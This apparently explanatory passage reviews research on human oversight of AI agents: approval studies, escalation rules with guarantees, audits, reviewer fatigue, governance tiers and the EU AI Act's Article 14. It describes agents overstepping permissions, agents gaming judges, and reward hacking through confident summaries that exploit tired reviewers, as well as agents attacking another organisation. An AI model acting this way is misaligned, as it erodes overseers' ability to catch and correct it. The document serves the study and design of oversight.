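| Model screens first | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Person's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

People who saw every action still let through about 40% of those that overstepped. In the second group, the model had flagged all seven, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. A checker that flags every problem therefore gives no protection if the person reading the flags approves the actions anyway.

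The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". When the assistant then asked about an overstepping action, people approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that had to review every action.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and the model-screened group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The overstepping actions were also mild. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have welcomed the help.

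Preventing bad actions may be easier than getting people to catch them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 people supervising agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping the ones they could see.

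*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users more often let agents act without approval for each action, but also interrupt them more often. It also cites Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

### Reading only what the checkers flag

Escalation means passing a case from automatic checking to a human. Suppose agents produce 10,000 outputs a day, and 500 of them are wrong. Two AI checkers examine every output. Each misses 20% of the wrong outputs and flags 5% of the correct ones, and a person reads anything that either checker flags.

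If the checkers miss errors independently, both miss 4% of the wrong outputs, so 20 errors pass. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, that share rises to 10.4% by the earlier formula for false agreement, and 52 errors pass.

The checkers flag between 448 and 480 wrong outputs and about 930 correct ones, so people review about 1,400 cases, two thirds of which contain no error. At five minutes each, the review takes about 115 hours, a full day's work for about 15 people.

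The calculation also assumes that people recognise every error they read. If they miss one in five, at least 90 more errors get through, which is more than the two checkers let past. Helping people recognise errors would then do more good than improving the checkers.

A designer could reduce the load by automatically rejecting any output that both checkers flag. With correlated misses, this would spare people about 375 cases, or 31 hours of review, a day. It would also discard about 24 correct outputs, assuming the checkers' false alarms are independent.

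An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 outputs a day, that difference would mean 960 more cases to review.

When people can't read every flagged case, starting with the riskiest is not always best, because a reviewer may be unable to fix a very risky case but able to correct a less risky one in a minute. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about them, how much harm they could cause and how long they take to review. When only 20% of the cases could be reviewed, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong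 answers but did better on another. The result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

Sending human reviewers more cases can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for 25 cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer judged every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the system escalated only 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones. These results follow from the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

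### Escalation rules with a guarantee

In the illustration, the checkers' error rates were given. In practice, a designer has to decide how confident a checker must be before the system accepts its verdict without a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a rule for this, using models that judge which of two texts people would prefer:

1. People judge a sample of cases, called the calibration set. The main experiment used 500.
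2. The model judges the same cases and gives each verdict a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Starting with a very high confidence threshold, λ, a program counts how often the verdicts above it disagree with people's. It then adds a margin for chance.
4. The program lowers λ for as long as the disagreement rate, including the margin, stays within the designer's limit, α.
5. On new cases, the system accepts verdicts at or above the last λ that passed and escalates the rest.

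The guarantee is that

P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds unless the calibration set was unrepresentative by chance, and the designer also limits the probability of that. Jung and colleagues set the limit at 10%. Suppose α is 10% and 200 verdicts lie above some threshold. If 12 of them disagree with people, the measured rate is 6% and the rate with the margin is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If 16 disagree, the measured rate is 8% but the rate with the margin is about 11%, so the threshold fails.

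The researchers measured the model's confidence by prompting it five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results. They also saved money by having a cheap model judge each case first and passing the case to a stronger model only if the cheap model's confidence was low.

In a test on comparing summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system judged 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case. With a threshold set without the margin, GPT-4 judged 57.7% of the cases but met the target in fewer than half of the trials.

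Meeting the guarantee can take a lot of human time. If people had to decide the remaining 44.3% of 10,000 daily cases, they would need about 370 hours, over three times as long as in the earlier illustration. The guarantee is also of agreement with people, who may be wrong, and it depends on new cases resembling the calibration set. They would not if agents had learned to exploit a judge, as DeepMind's solver did.

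Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, built a similar rule for peer exchange. Three models discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, a program looks up past exchanges in which the leading answer had similar support, and calculates a cautious estimate of the chance that the present answer is right:

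L = share of similar cases that were right − allowance for differences − √(ln(TK/δ) / 2k).

Here T is the number of rounds, K is the number of group sizes the program tries, k is the number of similar cases in a group, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is too high. The system acts on the answer if L is high enough, and a person decides if L is still too low after the last round.

On MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge test, this system acted on 71.1% of the questions, and 93.9% of those answers were right. It acted on wrong answers to 4.4% of all questions, compared with 15.5% for a rule that acted whenever the models agreed, so agreement after an exchange is a poor reason to skip human review.

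The system performed much better than its guarantee, which allowed it to act wrongly on up to 38% of the questions. One reason the guarantee was so weak is the formula's last term. With the researchers' settings, this term is nearly 0.08 even for the largest group, of 512 similar cases, so the system could never estimate an answer's chance of being right at more than about 92%. A simple confidence threshold, tuned to act on the same share of questions, was about as accurate as the rule. The rule's advantage is that the designer can state an acceptable risk in advance instead of searching for a threshold on each task.

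### Auditing finished work

Escalation can't reveal the errors that every checker misses, so a person also has to review a sample of the outputs that passed. In the illustration, about 8,600 outputs pass each day. An auditor who read 1,000 of them over a week would expect to find about two errors if the checkers' misses were independent and about six if they had a correlation of 0.4. This would take 83 hours, but a few weeks of it would show the designer whether the second checker adds as much protection as it seems to.

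An audit's usefulness depends on how well the auditor can spot errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this ability, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the studies, an agent carried out tasks on the web and kept a record of its steps, with screenshots.

In the first study, people ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

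The second study tested three ways to summarise finished tasks. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

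For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new people each checked eight answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one:

| Measure | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
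| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two verdicts out of 48, which could easily be chance. The new display mainly made people faster and more confident, and their confidence rose most when they had missed an error. The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed, because they reflected the agent's own record even where it was false.

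Everyday reviewers may check less carefully than these participants. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much research on overseeing AI uses artificial checking tasks. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning an agent displayed because reading it took too much time or attention. Expertise may not solve the problem if people run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed them.

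### Setting rules, tests and limits

A person can also control a system without reading its individual outputs. The people who ran Anthropic's automated research did much of their work this way, by choosing the problem, the data and the scoring. Reid and colleagues, in their guide for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommend several limits for systems of many agents:

- Each reviewer has a maximum load. If the queue exceeds it, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers.
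- Automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people decide those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have a large effect.
- Reviewers can stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo changes that have not yet taken effect.
- Stopping an agent also stops any agents it has started, which might otherwise keep running unnoticed.

When the queue of cases waiting for human review grows, reviewers come under pressure to approve faster. Slowing the agents down keeps the time per case the same, but gives up some of the speed that made them attractive.

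Rules work only if the system recognises the actions they cover. Yan also built a program that classified an agent's tools by their consequences so that it could enforce people's rules. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person lowered this only to 11%, because the program made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

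### How oversight can wear down the overseer

The arrangements above treat a reviewer's skill as fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that reviewers lose skill by doing the job.

An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while checking plans, commands and results that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Most requests are harmless, so people begin to approve them by habit. The agent also does the work that would have helped them build or keep the skills they need to spot a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare times it fails.

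Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If a developer treated these approvals as a sign of good work and trained on them, agents would produce more summaries of that kind. This would be reward hacking, because the agents would be exploiting the reviewers' tiredness.

The evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. Yan's participants approved 40% of overstepping actions, which shows that people already miss a lot within minutes. The claim about long-term decline relies largely on evidence from related areas, such as older kinds of automation and essay writing with chatbots, and the training loop is a prediction.

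Their remedies address both the design of agents and the organisation of work:

- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it can't anchor them.
- The agent finishes a meaningful unit of work and presents all the changes together, instead of interrupting at every step.
- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
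- The organisation plants known errors among the cases. Reviewers who miss them take a break, change tasks or retrain.
- Reviewers don't benefit from the outputs they approve, and managers don't reward them for approving more.

Planted errors are especially useful because they let a designer measure how often reviewers catch errors instead of guessing. If reviewers catch 80% of 200 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably within six points of 80%. The method doesn't measure how well they catch kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the results.

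One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to assess, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in a plan already under way. To the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, they reply that explanations also take attention and can create misplaced trust, which fits the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. A third objection is that better-aligned systems won't need close supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers align systems partly by training on human ratings, which would be less reliable if the raters were tired or unskilled.

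The same argument can support more automatic checking. Programs don't tire, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend using them for anything that requires no judgement. In the earlier illustration, halving each checker's false-alarm rate would spare human reviewers about 460 cases a day, or 38 hours of work, without letting more errors through.

More automation also brings back Bainbridge's problem, since people would see fewer cases and get less practice. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people even when a program could handle them. This takes time, but it keeps reviewers in practice and gives the organisation human judgements to test the automatic checkers against.

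### Who can intervene

A reviewer who finds an error also needs the power to act on it, but other organisations may control some of the agents. Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers according to the rules all their agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It sets their permissions, keeps all the logs and can stop any of them.

Under federated governance, several organisations work within shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Each can stop its own agents but depends on the rules to deal with other organisations' agents.

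In an open environment, agents interact on public infrastructure with no common authority. An organisation can restrict its own agent and refuse to deal with agents it can't verify. Any further control depends on standards that participants adopt voluntarily.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent places an order based on a wrong price from another agent. The company's reviewer can cancel the order wherever the price came from. If the company runs both agents, the reviewer can also correct the price and search the logs for other orders that relied on it. If the price came from a supplier's agent in a shared marketplace, the reviewer needs the marketplace or the supplier to correct it. In an open environment, there may be nobody to contact, and other buyers may keep receiving the same price.

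The tier depends on where an organisation deploys its agents, and it is easy to misjudge. A company may control every agent in its customer-service system until a customer sends their own agent to make a complaint. Even when one organisation controls all the agents, they can harm others, as when agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its outputs and stay alert to the tendency to trust automation too much. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse an output.

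A person who reads only flagged cases has these powers only over those cases. Oversight of the rest depends on the audits, tests and limits around the checkers. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such frameworks for describing what overseers must be able to do but offering little on whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

The duty does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the requirements whose dates the Commission proposed to change. The final amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. The obligations begin in August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, according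 to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.
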